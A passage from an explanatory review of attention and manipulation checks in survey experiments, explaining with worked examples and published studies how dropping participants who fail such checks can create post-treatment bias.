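A feeling may have faded by the time the researcher asks about it, or acting on it may have removed it, as when an angry participant has since punished the person responsible. The check would then fail even though the treatment had worked. The opposite error is also possible, because people may infer what they felt from what they did. A participant who punished someone might conclude that they must have been angry. In the experiment with the article about the draft, people who have just said they oppose the war might justify their answer by saying that a draft is likely. The check would then succeed even if the article had turned them against the war for another reason.

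The delay harms factual questions less. Kane and Barabas found no evidence that people answered them less accurately just after the outcome measure than just before it, and they recommend asking them after it. The two positions are only a few seconds apart when the outcome is a single question, so forgetting could matter more after a long questionnaire.

Leaving an attention check until the end of a long study makes less sense. Hauser and colleagues warn that people who read the treatment carefully may be tired by then and fail the check. This doesn't always happen, since the later check in YouGov's experiment had the higher pass rate. But a check at the end still measures attention at the wrong time.

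Another solution is to give the check to people who don't answer the outcome question. A researcher can do this in a pilot study, where the check can be as direct as she likes because the outcome isn't measured. To learn whether the treatment also works on the main sample, she can randomly assign some participants in the main experiment to answer the check instead of the outcome question. This shows whether the article changed expectations in the same population at the same time, but it leaves a smaller sample for the outcome. It also can't show whether the people whose expectations changed most were the ones who turned against the war, though that relationship would only be a correlation.

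### Measures that participants do not notice

A researcher can also look for signs of the construct in what participants are already doing. Hauser and colleagues suggest having observers rate how angry each participant looks on video, without knowing which treatment that participant received. Other possible measures are how far people stand from someone, how often they stumble over words, and whether an essay contains more angry words than fearful ones. A recording that starts before the treatment and runs to the end is less likely to draw attention than one that starts halfway through.

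The easiest such measure online is the time people spend on a page. In the mock vignette studies, people who answered all the practice questions correctly spent between 63% and 204% longer reading the experimental texts than people who answered none correctly. Reading time can therefore help identify people who skipped the article about the draft, although someone who left the page open while doing something else would wrongly appear attentive. Giving the same answer to every item in a list is another warning sign, and checking for it requires no extra effort from participants.

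Some physical measures are as intrusive as a question. Hauser and colleagues mention asking people to spit into a tube so researchers can measure a stress hormone, which may be the most memorable part of the study. They also say a hidden camera would probably have avoided the trouble in the pen experiment, but secret filming raises questions of consent.

Behavior is often ambiguous, too. Kassam and Mendes had two people watch silent videos of their participants and rate how angry and ashamed they looked. On a five-point scale, the anger group scored 1.59 for anger, compared with 1.19 for people who were not criticized. But the shame group scored 1.46, not significantly different from the anger group, and the two groups looked about equally ashamed. The videos could show that the criticism had upset people, but not which emotion it had produced.

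Word counts can also mislead. Hauser and colleagues propose measuring how connected people feel to others by counting how often they write "we" instead of "I". In the commitment experiment, participants told to write about their bond with a partner would have used "we" more often whether or not they felt more committed.

Feelings are hard to measure without asking people about them. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* advises against inferring feelings from facial expressions or physiological data, since these don't always match what people feel. A sensible compromise is to run a pilot study that asks people directly and also records something unobtrusive, such as facial expressions. If the two agree, the researcher has some reason to rely on the unobtrusive measure in the main experiment, where asking could change the result.

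## Why dropping participants who fail can bias an experiment

Inattention can shrink an effect of −10 points among people who read the draft article to −6 in the whole group. To recover the −10, a researcher might ask everyone a factual question about what they read and drop those who get it wrong. Many researchers do something like this. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations in which researchers had dropped participants for failing a manipulation check or another check that came after the treatment.

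Dropping participants who fail a check can bias an experiment because the treatment may affect who passes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike before anyone reads anything, but the people who pass after reading one article may differ from those who pass after reading another. A check result that the treatment could have affected is a post-treatment variable, and the error that comes from selecting on such a variable, or controlling for it, is called post-treatment bias. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review article, traces knowledge of this bias to papers by Cochran in 1957 and Rosenbaum in 1984.

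### Potential outcomes and always-passers

Let Y(1) be the support for the war that a person would report after reading the draft article, and Y(0) the support the same person would report after reading the other article. The draft article's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The researcher sees only one of these two numbers for each person, so she has to compare groups.

Each person also has two potential results on the check. S(1) is 1 if the person would pass after the draft article and 0 if they would fail, and S(0) is defined the same way for the other article. These two results sort people into four types.

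| Type | Passes after the draft article, S(1) | Passes after the other article, S(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-passers | 1 | 1 |
| Draft-only passers | 1 | 0 |
| Other-only passers | 0 | 1 |
| Never-passers | 0 | 0 |

A father with a 19-year-old son might read every word about a draft and skim anything else, making him a draft-only passer. Someone so upset by the draft article that they forget the detail in the question would be an other-only passer. Aronow and colleagues mention stress and differences in treatment length as two ways a treatment could change who passes.

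A person's type doesn't depend on which article they actually get. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that researchers can therefore treat it like age or any other trait people bring to the experiment. Random assignment puts about the same share of each type in both groups, so the average effect within a type is well defined. Frangakis and Rubin proposed this way of dividing people in 2002 and called it principal stratification.

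But nobody can see which type a participant is. A person who passes after reading the draft article could be an always-passer or a draft-only passer. If the researcher drops everyone who fails, she is left with always-passers and draft-only passers in the draft group, and always-passers and other-only passers in the other group, so she is no longer comparing the same kinds of people.

### A false effect among people who pass

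Suppose the draft article has no effect on anyone's support for the war, but it holds people's attention better than the other article. Suppose also that nobody would pass the check only if given the other article, and that the remaining types of participants differ in how much they support the war.

| Type | Share of participants | Average support after either article |
|---|---|---|
| Always-passers | 60% | 60 |
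| Draft-only passers | 20% | 40 |
| Never-passers | 20% | 50 |

With everyone included, both groups average 54 and the researcher correctly finds no effect. If she drops those who fail, the draft group averages (0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) / 0.8 = 55. Only always-passers remain in the other group, and they average 60. The article now seems to lower support by 5 points, as she predicted.

Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, give a formula for this error when nobody passes only under the control treatment. They compare the result among people who pass with the true average effect on everyone who would pass if treated. In terms of the draft article, the error is

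(average Y(0) of draft-only passers − average Y(0) of always-passers) × share of draft-only passers ÷ (share of draft-only passers + share of always-passers).

Here the error is (40 − 60) × 0.2 / 0.8 = −5. It would be zero if the article didn't cause anyone to pass who would otherwise have failed, or if these draft-only passers would have supported the war as much as the always-passers. If the draft-only passers supported the war more than the always-passers, the error would be positive and could hide a real drop in support.

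### Why equal failure rates are not enough

In that example, the researcher could suspect bias because 80% of one group passed and only 60% of the other. But excluding participants can bias the result even when the failure rates match. Aronow and colleagues show this with an example in which three types of participant are equally common and the treatment affects nobody's outcome. In the version below, the outcome is 1 for people who support the war and 0 for people who oppose it.

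| Type | Share | Outcome after either article | Passes after the draft article | Passes after the other article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-only passers | 1/3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Other-only passers | 1/3 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Always-passers | 1/3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Imagine 300 people in each group, 100 of each type. In both groups, 100 people fail and 100 people support the war. After exclusion, the draft group has 100 supporters and 100 opponents, so its average outcome is 1/2. The other group has 200 opponents and an average of 0. The comparison of people who pass therefore gives an effect of 1/2, or 50 percentage points, even though the true effect is zero for every type. (Aronow and colleagues print −1/2, but their own numbers give +1/2. The argument works either way.)

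An error this large needs an extreme case. If a share f fails in each group and the treatment changes nobody's outcome, the error is

q ÷ (1 − f) × (average outcome of draft-only passers − average outcome of other-only passers),

where q is the share of draft-only passers, which must equal the share of other-only passers if the failure rates match. Everyone who passes after only one article fails after the other, so q can't be larger than f. In the example above, q and f are both 1/3 and the two types differ by 1, which gives 1/2. With ratings from 0 to 100 and a difference of 20 points between the two types, the error is at most 1.5 points if 7% fail, but could reach 8.6 points if 30% fail.

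Aronow and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 1,000 participants in which the treatment had no effect. The bias tended to grow as more people failed and as the people who passed under one treatment differed more from those who passed under the other. It also grew when passing under one treatment was less predictive of passing under the other.

Aronow and colleagues also found that groups with similar failure rates lost different kinds of people in a real survey experiment about using nuclear weapons. Two of its five groups had failure rates of 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first and 63.7% in the second. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had weighted the data to resemble an earlier sample and, if the five groups were equally large, only about 35 and 41 people failed. Still, a gap of 39 percentage points is hard to explain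 by chance.

### An unmeasured trait behind passing and the outcome

The types can bias a comparison only if their outcomes differ. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, use a trait that the researcher hasn't measured to explain why outcomes would differ.

Their example is a civics class meant to get students to vote. Suppose the class makes some students more interested in politics but has no effect on voting, and that richer students are both more easily interested and more likely to vote. A researcher looks only at students whose interest is still low after the class. Many of the richer students who took it are now interested, so the low-interest students are mostly poor. Among students who did not take the class, the low-interest group still includes some richer ones. This second group will vote more, so the class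 will seem to have reduced voting.

Dropping people who fail a check works the same way. Call the unmeasured trait u, and let k be the amount by which the outcome rises with each unit of u. If k and the treatment effect are the same for everyone, the comparison of people who pass gives

true effect + k × (average u among those who pass in the treatment group − average u among those who pass in the control group).

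The second part is the bias. The difference in brackets is the imbalance that selection created, and k converts it into points on the outcome. In the full sample, random assignment makes the expected difference zero, so k doesn't matter. After exclusion, there is no bias only if the trait has no effect on the outcome or the two groups happen to stay balanced on it. The bias can go in either direction, and the researcher can't calculate it because she hasn't measured u.

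Suppose that u is interest in politics, measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed. People pass the check after the other article if their interest is above −0.5. The draft article is more gripping, so people pass after reading it if their interest is above −1. These are the averages, which follow from formulas in the appendix by Montgomery and colleagues:

| | Draft article | Other article | Difference |
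|---|---|---|---|
| Share who pass | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| Average interest, everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average interest, those who pass | 0.29 | 0.51 | −0.22 |
| Average interest, those who fail | −1.53 | −1.14 | −0.38 |

If support for the war rises by 10 points with each standard deviation of interest, dropping those who fail produces a false effect of 10 × (−0.22) = −2.2 points. With 200 participants, sampling error would hide this effect. Sampling error shrinks as the experiment grows but the bias stays the same size, so with 10,000 participants the false effect would be almost four standard errors from zero.

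This bias again comes from the mixture of types. The draft-only passers are the people whose interest in politics lies between −1 and −0.5. They support the war less than always-passers because they are less interested in politics.

Keeping everyone and controlling for the check result in a regression doesn't help, as the last row of the table shows. The regression compares the experimental conditions separately among people who pass and people who fail, then takes a weighted average of the two differences. Both comparisons are biased in the same direction here, by −2.2 and −3.8 points, so the average is biased too, by about −2.6 points.

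Statisticians call this collider bias, because the article and the trait both affect the check result. Someone who passed after the duller article probably has more interest in politics than someone who passed after the gripping one, so among people who pass, the article they read is correlated with their interest. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that we should then expect a link between treatment and outcome even if the treatment affects nobody's outcome.

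*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* describes the assumption that no trait affects both attention and the outcome as stringent and likely to be false in many studies. It also warns of bias when the outcome affects attentiveness. For example, people who have just said that they strongly oppose the war might be annoyed and rush through the next question. Dropping people who get a factual question wrong can therefore cause bias even if the question is asked after the outcome is measured.

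*Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* offers some evidence that people who fail attention checks also differ in other traits. The 33 people excluded for repeatedly failing the checks differed from the 919 included on eight of ten questionnaires, among them measures of anxiety, impulsivity and self-control. These differences may be partly an artifact, because the checks were spread across the same set of questionnaires, and people who click without reading will get unusual scores whatever their actual traits.

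### Dropping people who did not reach the intended state

Exclusion can do even more damage when the check measures the construct the treatment is meant to change. Suppose the researcher wants to compare people who expect a draft with people who don't, so she drops anyone in the draft group who doesn't expect one and anyone in the other group who does. Medical researchers call this a per-protocol analysis. Hazlett and colleagues point out that it breaks the randomization because it selects on a post-treatment variable in both groups.

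In this invented example, the article again has no effect on anyone's support for the war:

| Who expects a draft | Share | Average support | Stays in the draft group | Stays in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects one whatever they read | 30% | 30 | Yes | No |
| Expects one only after the draft article | 30% | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Does not expect one whatever they read | 40% | 60 | No | Yes |

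The people who expect a draft whatever they read might distrust the government, which would also explain why they oppose the war. After exclusion, the draft group averages 40 and the other group 55.7. The researcher finds a drop of almost 16 points, which comes from the exclusions rather than her article. Dropping participants left the distrustful people on one side of the comparison and the trusting people on the other.

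The always-passers in this example are the people whose expectation the article can change, and they are the people she cares about. If she instead counted expecting a draft as passing in both groups, the always-passers would be those who expect one whatever they read. The article can't lower their support by making them expect a draft, because they already expect one. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, also warn that always-passers can be rare or absent when the control group receives nothing meant to produce the state.

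With everyone included, both groups average 48, so the comparison correctly shows that the article had no effect. Keeping everyone gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of assigning people to the article (the intention-to-treat effect), but it doesn't measure the effect of *expecting a draft*. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* explains that the intention-to-treat effect can be smaller or larger than the effect of the state a researcher wants to produce, because an article may leave some readers' expectations unchanged and may also affect people in other ways.

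### When exclusion is safe

Dropping people who fail does not unbalance the groups if the treatment changes nobody's pass or fail result, so that S(1) = S(0) for every participant. There are then no draft-only or other-only passers. Everyone who passes in either group is an always-passer, and random assignment has made them comparable across groups.

The surest way to keep the treatment from affecting who is dropped is to give the check first, since the treatment can't change an answer already given. Aronow and colleagues say their criticism doesn't apply to such checks, and Montgomery and colleagues recommend collecting all attention checks before random assignment.

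A check that comes after the treatment can also be safe. Hazlett and colleagues count a variable as post-treatment only if the treatment could have influenced it, regardless of when the researcher measures it, so year of birth would be safe to ask at the end of a survey. It is much harder to be confident that an attention check is safe, even one about sports or favorite colors. Montgomery and colleagues point out that a treatment may change how engaged people are or what they are holding in memory. A reader still worrying about a draft might miss a hidden instruction that they would have noticed after a dull article.

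Attention may also be part of how the treatment works. If the draft article lowers support partly because it makes people read more closely, dropping careless readers removes some of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. The preprint *Controlling for careless responding requires causal justification* argues that carelessness can play several causal roles, and that there is therefore no general rule for dealing with it.

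Even a safe exclusion changes whom the result describes. The researcher now has the average effect on people who pass this particular check, and she can't assume that it applies to those who fail. Nor are the people who pass the same as the people who are really attentive. Take the invented check from earlier, which 630 of 700 attentive people and 60 of 300 inattentive people pass, and suppose she gives it before the article. If the article lowers support by 10 points in attentive people and does nothing to the rest, the expected effects are:

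| Group | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −7.0 |
| People who pass the check | −9.1 |
| People who are really attentive | −10.0 |

All three figures are correct for the people they describe. The −9.1 is closer to the effect on attentive people, but it would be further from that effect if the 70 attentive people who failed reacted more strongly than the 630 who passed.

Nakamura and Imai simulated experiments in which attention was fixed before the treatment. The effect on people who passed three imperfect checks was a substantially biased estimate of the effect on attentive people. The simulation made this bias likely, because the same random errors that helped attentive people pass also made the treatment work better on them. Real errors, such as a slip of the finger, may be unrelated to how people respond to a treatment such as an article, and the bias would then be smaller.

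### Why balance cannot prove that exclusion is safe

Researchers who have already dropped people sometimes defend the decision with a balance test, showing that the two groups failed at similar rates or that the people who remain are similar in age, sex and education. Such tests can reveal a problem. If the treatment changes nobody's check result, the failure rates should match, apart from chance, and so should the traits of those who pass. A clear difference means the treatment affected who passed. In the nuclear weapons experiment, the share of women among those who failed suggested such an effect, although the failure rates did not.

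Finding no differences proves much less. The treatment might make some people pass and an equal number fail, as in the example with three types. If those types had the same average age and the same share of women, tests of age and sex would show no imbalance, but the false effect of 50 percentage points would remain. Testing more traits helps only if they are related to the trait that causes the bias.

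Balance tests can also miss an imbalance in the trait that is biasing the estimate. In the example with interest in politics, suppose the researcher had measured interest before the experiment and had 100 people in each group. Among those who passed, the expected gap in interest is 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.12. A test at the usual 5% level would find no significant difference about 55% of the time.

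## What exclusion did to results in published experiments

Researchers drop participants often enough for this bias to matter. In 42% of the articles that one leading psychology journal published in 2019, researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. Montgomery and colleagues read all 75 articles with experiments that three top political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. In 11 of them (14.7%), researchers had dropped cases because of something that happened after the treatment. In another eight (10.7%), they had done this and also controlled for a post-treatment variable. So about a quarter of the articles left out cases in a way that could bias their results. In six of these, cases were lost because participants quit, but in the others the researchers chose whom to leave out, for example people who had failed a check.

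Some critics say researchers in other fields exclude too few people. In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) reviewed 49 online studies of human behavior. Of these, 80% screened performance on a task, but only 39% screened questionnaire answers for carelessness. *Careless Responding*, which includes a similar review of two psychology journals, found that most researchers who paid people to take part online did little or no screening. According to *To be or not to be in the sample?* (2020), some accounting researchers try to increase statistical power by dropping people who fail manipulation checks, while others keep them to protect the randomization.

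### Careless answers that hide an effect

The best-known evidence for exclusion comes from the paper in which Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced the IMC. They asked 213 people at New York University to imagine lying on a hot beach while a companion offers to fetch a cold soda. The only place selling drinks was a fancy resort in one version and a run-down grocery store in the other. Participants stated the most they would pay. Earlier research had found that people offer more for the same drink when it comes from a resort. After this question and one other, participants took an IMC, and 46% failed it.

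| | Resort | Grocery store | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the IMC | $3.04 | $2.05 | $0.99 |
| Failed the IMC | $2.43 | $3.05 | −$0.62 |

With everyone included, the resort raised the price by about $0.25, which was not statistically significant. Among people who passed the check, it raised the price by almost a dollar (p < 0.01).

Excluding the people who failed, nearly half of the sample, made the estimate more precise, although a smaller sample usually makes it less precise. The prices they named had a standard deviation of about $5.10, compared with $1.90 for those who passed, so excluding them lowered the standard error of the resort's effect from about $0.51 to $0.35. A few absurdly high prices could have caused much of that spread. If so, comparing medians or capping the prices might have revealed the effect without excluding anyone.

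The experiment is less convincing as evidence that people who fail an IMC respond differently to a treatment. The effect was significant in one group and not in the other, but the difference of $1.61 between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.125). Its 95% confidence interval ran from roughly −$0.50 to $3.70, so the two groups may have responded equally. The second question gave a similar result. People rated how likely they were to go to a football game in freezing weather, with a ticket they had either bought or received for free. Having paid raised the average rating by 0.53 points on a nine-point scale in the full sample and by 0.82 among those who passed. Neither effect was quite significant, and the difference in effect between people who passed and people who failed could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

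People who failed the IMC might also have read the question but not cared where the soda came from. Oppenheimer and colleagues doubted this because, in their second study, people who failed at first and had to retry the IMC until they passed did offer more for the soda from the resort. Post-treatment bias is also unlikely to explain the result in the table, even though the IMC came last. The two versions differed by only a few words, which would hardly change who noticed a hidden instruction shortly afterwards.

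### Careless answers that create a correlation

Zorowitz and colleagues showed that careless answers can make two variables look related when they aren't, especially in studies of psychiatric symptoms. Most researchers assume that such answers only add noise.

Suppose an online study compares depression scores with accuracy on a learning task, and the two are unrelated among people who answer carefully. These people make up 85% of the sample, score 5 points on the depression questionnaire on average and get 80% of the task right. The other 15% click at random. Because most people report few symptoms, random clicking gives them a higher average of 11 points, and they get only 50% of the task right. If the scores within each group have standard deviations of 5 points on the questionnaire and 10 percentage points on the task, the covariance in the full sample is

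0.85 × 0.15 × (11 − 5) × (50 − 80) ≈ −23.

Dividing this by the full sample's two standard deviations, about 5.4 and 14.7, gives a correlation of −0.29. The researcher would conclude that depressed people learn badly, although she has only found that careless people do badly on the task and score high on the depression questionnaire. If most people scored near the middle of the questionnaire, random clicking would not raise anyone's score and the false correlation would disappear.

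To see whether this happens in practice, Zorowitz and colleagues had 386 people fill in symptom questionnaires and then learn by trial and error which of three options paid off most often. The questionnaires included items to which some answers were impossible or very improbable, such as "I competed in the 1917 Summer Olympic Games". Twenty-two percent of participants gave such an answer at least once. They scored an average of 10.7 on a depression questionnaire, compared with 4.8 for everyone else. Excluding them reduced the share of the sample that reached the cutoff for hypomania, a milder form of mania, from 13% to 4%, close to the 5% found in surveys of the general population.

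In the full sample, depression scores correlated with many measures of performance on the task. These correlations were no longer significant after Zorowitz and colleagues excluded the 22%. Removing the same number of people at random left far more of the correlations significant, so the smaller sample was not the main reason. Excluding only the 7% who did no better than chance on the task made little difference, although it is the most common kind of screening in such studies. In a second study with 393 people and a harder task, either kind of screening removed the false correlations.

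A larger sample makes this problem worse, because the false correlation stays about the same size but is more often significant. *Careless Responding* tested how much this matters by reanalyzing data from three high-profile articles whose authors had rigorously screened out careless participants. Many of the published effects would have been larger, some dramatically, if the authors had kept them in the data.

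Exclusion could also remove people with real symptoms, since depression may make it harder to concentrate. Zorowitz and colleagues compared people with a clinical diagnosis of depression to healthy participants. Patients failed a check in 10 of 45 sessions (22%) and healthy participants in 6 of 20 (30%). The samples are too small to settle the question, but they show no sign that depressed people fail more often.

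False correlations of this kind are a weaker reason to exclude people from a randomized experiment. Random assignment puts about the same share of careless people in both groups, so their answers normally shrink the difference between the groups rather than create one. An exception is a treatment that itself makes people careless, such as a very long article, because random answers could then pull that group's average toward the middle of the scale. But such a treatment also affects who passes a later check, so excluding people who fail it can cause bias.

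The false correlations matter when an experimenter uses a check as a mediator. Careless people who give unusual answers to both the check and the outcome question can make it look as if the construct measured by the check caused the outcome.

### Results from 194,433 participants

Lundmark and colleagues compared results with and without exclusion on a much larger scale, in work they presented at a conference in Berlin in 2025. They used online experiments that four American laboratories had run between 2015 and 2019 to test 20 newly discovered effects five times each. Every experiment had a check after the treatment and the outcome. One laboratory had deleted the data of everyone who failed, which made a comparison impossible for its experiments. The remaining data came from 66 runs with 194,433 participants.

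About 40% of them failed, though the rate varied a great deal. In one run only 34% passed, and in another 87% did.

| | Everyone | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the treatment | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Runs with a significant effect, out of 66 | 57 | 57 | 22 as expected, 5 reversed |

Dropping the people who failed the checks made the average effect slightly larger but hardly changed what a researcher would have concluded. Two effects became significant and two stopped being significant.

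A short calculation explains why exclusion achieved so little. Suppose a share p of participants pass, and the effect among people who fail is r times the effect among people who pass. If answers vary equally in both groups and exclusion causes no bias, dropping the people who fail multiplies the effect, measured in standard errors, by

√p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × r).

If 60% of participants pass the check, and the effect is 0.06 among them and 0.02 among those who fail, excluding those who fail multiplies the expected test statistic by 0.775/0.733, or about 1.06. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting its effect would then have an 84% chance. Lundmark and colleagues report rounded averages, so the true gain in the test statistic could be anywhere from nothing to about 12%. At the same pass rate, exclusion would make the experiment less likely to detect an effect if the effect among those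 who fail were more than 44% as large as among those who pass.

By the same formula, exclusion can also help. If the people who fail the check don't respond to the treatment at all, dropping them from a sample in which they make up 40% makes the effect 1.29 times as large relative to its standard error, which would raise an 80% chance of detecting it to 95%. Exclusion helps even more if their answers are unusually scattered, as in the soda experiment.

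But many people who failed the checks in the laboratories' experiments had evidently taken in the treatment. Lundmark and colleagues found a significant effect in the expected direction among those who failed in 22 of the 66 runs. If none of them had taken in the treatment, chance would have produced such an effect in only one or two runs.

The results also depended on the type of check:

| Type of check | How much larger the effect was among people who passed |
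|---|---|
| Question about the treatment | 0.08 |
| Plain instruction to choose a certain answer | 0.04 |
| Question about whether to use the participant's data | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Instruction hidden in a longer text | 0.00 (not significant) |

The hidden instruction is a version of the instructional manipulation check (IMC). People who missed it responded to the treatments just as strongly as people who followed it, so dropping them would have discarded useful data. This is much stronger evidence than the soda experiment, which had 213 participants and showed no significant difference between those who passed and those who failed.

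The experiments appear to come from the same project as a paper that was later retracted, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024), *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. Krosnick, Berent and Lundmark all contributed to that paper, which describes new discoveries by four coordinated laboratories. According to UC Santa Barbara, the laboratories replicated each discovery four times after the initial study, which would make five runs. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, quotes its reasons in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The journal found that the authors had misstated what the project was designed to test, had not preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, had chosen some of those analyses with knowledge of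 the data, and had reported their data and analyses incompletely.

These faults concern the claim that rigorous methods made the findings replicate. They give little reason to distrust a comparison of the same data with and without the people who failed the checks. But the laboratories may have picked effects that had shown up in pilot studies among people who passed, which would slightly bias the comparison in favor of exclusion.

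### People who answer a check from their own beliefs

Questions about the treatment may have produced the largest figure in the second table because they are the best way to find people who didn't read the treatment, or because they select people whose existing views fit the treatment they received.

Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, found this kind of selection in a survey experiment. Participants read a made-up news story about either economic decline or economic prosperity, then were asked which of the two it had described. Their answers reflected what they had already believed about the economy, even though the question seems simple and factual. Dropping those who answered incorrectly would have confirmed a hypothesis that was probably false.

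To see how, suppose 100 people are given each story, and half of each group are pessimists about the economy. Pessimists average 60 out of 100 on some political attitude and optimists average 50, whichever story they are given. In each group, 70 people read the story and pass the check. The other 30 skip it and answer the check from their own beliefs, so the 15 pessimists among them say "decline" and the 15 optimists say "prosperity".

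| | Decline story | Prosperity story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who pass | 50 pessimists, 35 optimists | 35 pessimists, 50 optimists | – |
| Their average attitude | 55.9 | 54.1 | 1.8 |
| People who fail | 15 optimists | 15 pessimists | – |
| Their average attitude | 50 | 60 | −10 |

The stories changed nobody's attitude, but after exclusion the decline story seems to raise attitudes by 1.8 points. The failure rate is 15% in both groups, so comparing failure rates would not reveal this false effect.

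This form of post-treatment bias tends to push results toward the researcher's hypothesis. She predicts that a story about decline will shift people's attitudes in the same direction as pessimism does, and exclusion leaves more pessimists in the group that read the story.

The example also suggests a way to tell selection from better detection. The effect among people who fail a check should be close to zero if the check only detects inattention, but could be reversed if it selects people by their beliefs, as in the last row. Lundmark and colleagues found five significant reversed effects, where chance would produce one or two. This may indicate selection, but all five could come from runs of a single odd experiment, and Lundmark and colleagues did not say which type of check was involved.

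There is better evidence that detection explains at least part of the gain. An instruction to select "Slightly disagree" is unrelated to the treatment, yet people who followed it showed larger effects than people who didn't. *Analyze the Attentive & Bypass Bias* also found larger effects among people who correctly answered questions about a practice passage before the experiment, when the treatment could not yet have influenced their answers.

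The remaining gap between 0.08 and 0.04 is hard to interpret. Questions about the treatment may detect inattention better, select people by their beliefs, or both. Different experiments apparently used different checks, so the ones that asked about the treatment may have had larger effects before anyone was excluded. So an experimenter can't assume that the whole gain from dropping people who fail such a question is a correction for inattention.

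### A check that removed the people who responded most

Excluding people can also make a real effect look weaker. In 2013, Press, Sagan and Valentino published a survey experiment on whether Americans would support using nuclear weapons. Participants read that Al Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, and that a nuclear strike had a 90% chance of destroying it. A conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the group. Support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike's chance of success fell. The 45% group was the only one in which a clear majority both approved of a nuclear strike and preferred it.

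Press and colleagues dropped everyone who answered a check question incorrectly. Participants had to say whether the article had described nuclear weapons as equally effective as conventional ones, moderately more effective or much more effective. In the group that read figures of 90% for nuclear weapons and 70% for conventional ones, the correct answer was "moderately". But someone who read the article carefully and remembered both numbers could still fail the check by judging 90% to be much better than 70%.

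Aronow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,733 people and kept those who failed the check. Support rose in steps, as in the original, when they dropped these people from the analysis, but was practically indistinguishable between the 45% and 70% groups when they included them. The check had excluded people for mistaking a moderate difference for a large one. Aronow and colleagues concluded that the public is even less opposed to using nuclear weapons than the original experiment had suggested.

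So the exclusions made a moderate advantage look less persuasive than it was. They also changed the makeup of the groups, because the people who failed differed from group to group in gender, political party, region, race and how important religion was to them.

The distortion in the original experiment may have been larger or smaller than in the replication. Participants in the replication could win a $100 bonus if they passed the check, which probably made them read more carefully. Aronow and colleagues could not estimate the possible bias in the original because they did not know how many people it had dropped. When researchers delete the data of people who fail, as one of the four laboratories in the larger comparison did, nobody can later find out what the exclusions changed.

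### Selecting people by a later opinion

The most dramatic example is an experiment that Montgomery and colleagues ran in April 2017 to demonstrate the problem. Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For half of them, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as one of 11 judges he might nominate to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, on a four-point scale, and how liberal or conservative she was.

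Most participants were Democrats, and mentioning Trump lowered support for Eid by 0.214 points. Montgomery and colleagues then imagined a reviewer who asks whether the effect depends on how close people feel to Eid politically. To find out, a researcher might split participants by the distance between where they placed themselves and where they placed Eid on a seven-point ideology scale.

| Analysis | Effect of mentioning Trump | 95% confidence interval |
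|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.214 | −0.301 to −0.127 |
| Only people within one point of Eid | +0.257 | 0.132 to 0.382 |
| Only people more than one point away | −0.460 | −0.567 to −0.353 |
| Everyone, controlling for distance from Eid | −0.057 | −0.138 to 0.024 |

In the second row, a link with Trump seems to make the judge more popular because the analysis compares conservatives who read about the link with centrists who did not, and conservatives are more likely to support a judge whom Trump likes. The groups differed because Trump's name changed where people placed her, raising her average rating from 3.8 to 4.8 on a scale from liberal (1) to conservative (7). People who felt close to her after reading about Trump were therefore mostly conservatives, with an average position of 4.6, while those who felt close to her without this information averaged 3.7.

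In both subsets, the confidence interval is well away from zero, so a researcher would have no statistical warning that anything was wrong. If she controlled for distance, she would also wrongly conclude that the endorsement had little or no effect of its own.

Dropping people who fail an attention check will rarely do this much damage. Montgomery and colleagues chose a variable that the treatment moved by almost a full point and that was closely tied to the outcome. A treatment is much less likely to have such a strong effect on whether people follow an instruction to select "Slightly disagree". The example is more relevant to checks that measure what people think or feel after the treatment, such as whether they expect a draft.

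Researchers can also cause this bias by dropping people whose behavior suggests they misunderstood the task. Montgomery and colleagues reanalyzed a 2015 laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber. Players decided whether to contribute to a shared pot. One player, the authority, could punish someone for not contributing. Some authorities received a fixed salary, and others earned more by collecting penalties. The original analysis left out cases in which the authority punished a contributor even though someone else had contributed nothing. Excluding these cases seems reasonable, since punishing a contributor defeats the purpose of the punishment and suggests confusion.

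But paying authorities for penalties might also change whom they punish, so the exclusions depended partly on the treatment. The original analysis controlled for behavior in earlier rounds, which the treatment could also have affected. When Montgomery and colleagues removed both the exclusions and the controls, the estimates changed substantially. The payments then had a significant effect only when the other players could see who had contributed and whom the authority had targeted.

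### When careless people belong in the sample

Exclusion can also defeat the purpose of a study when carelessness is part of the behavior being studied. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about research on phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords or money. People who don't read closely are likely to be among the victims, so a researcher who removes them may underestimate the danger.

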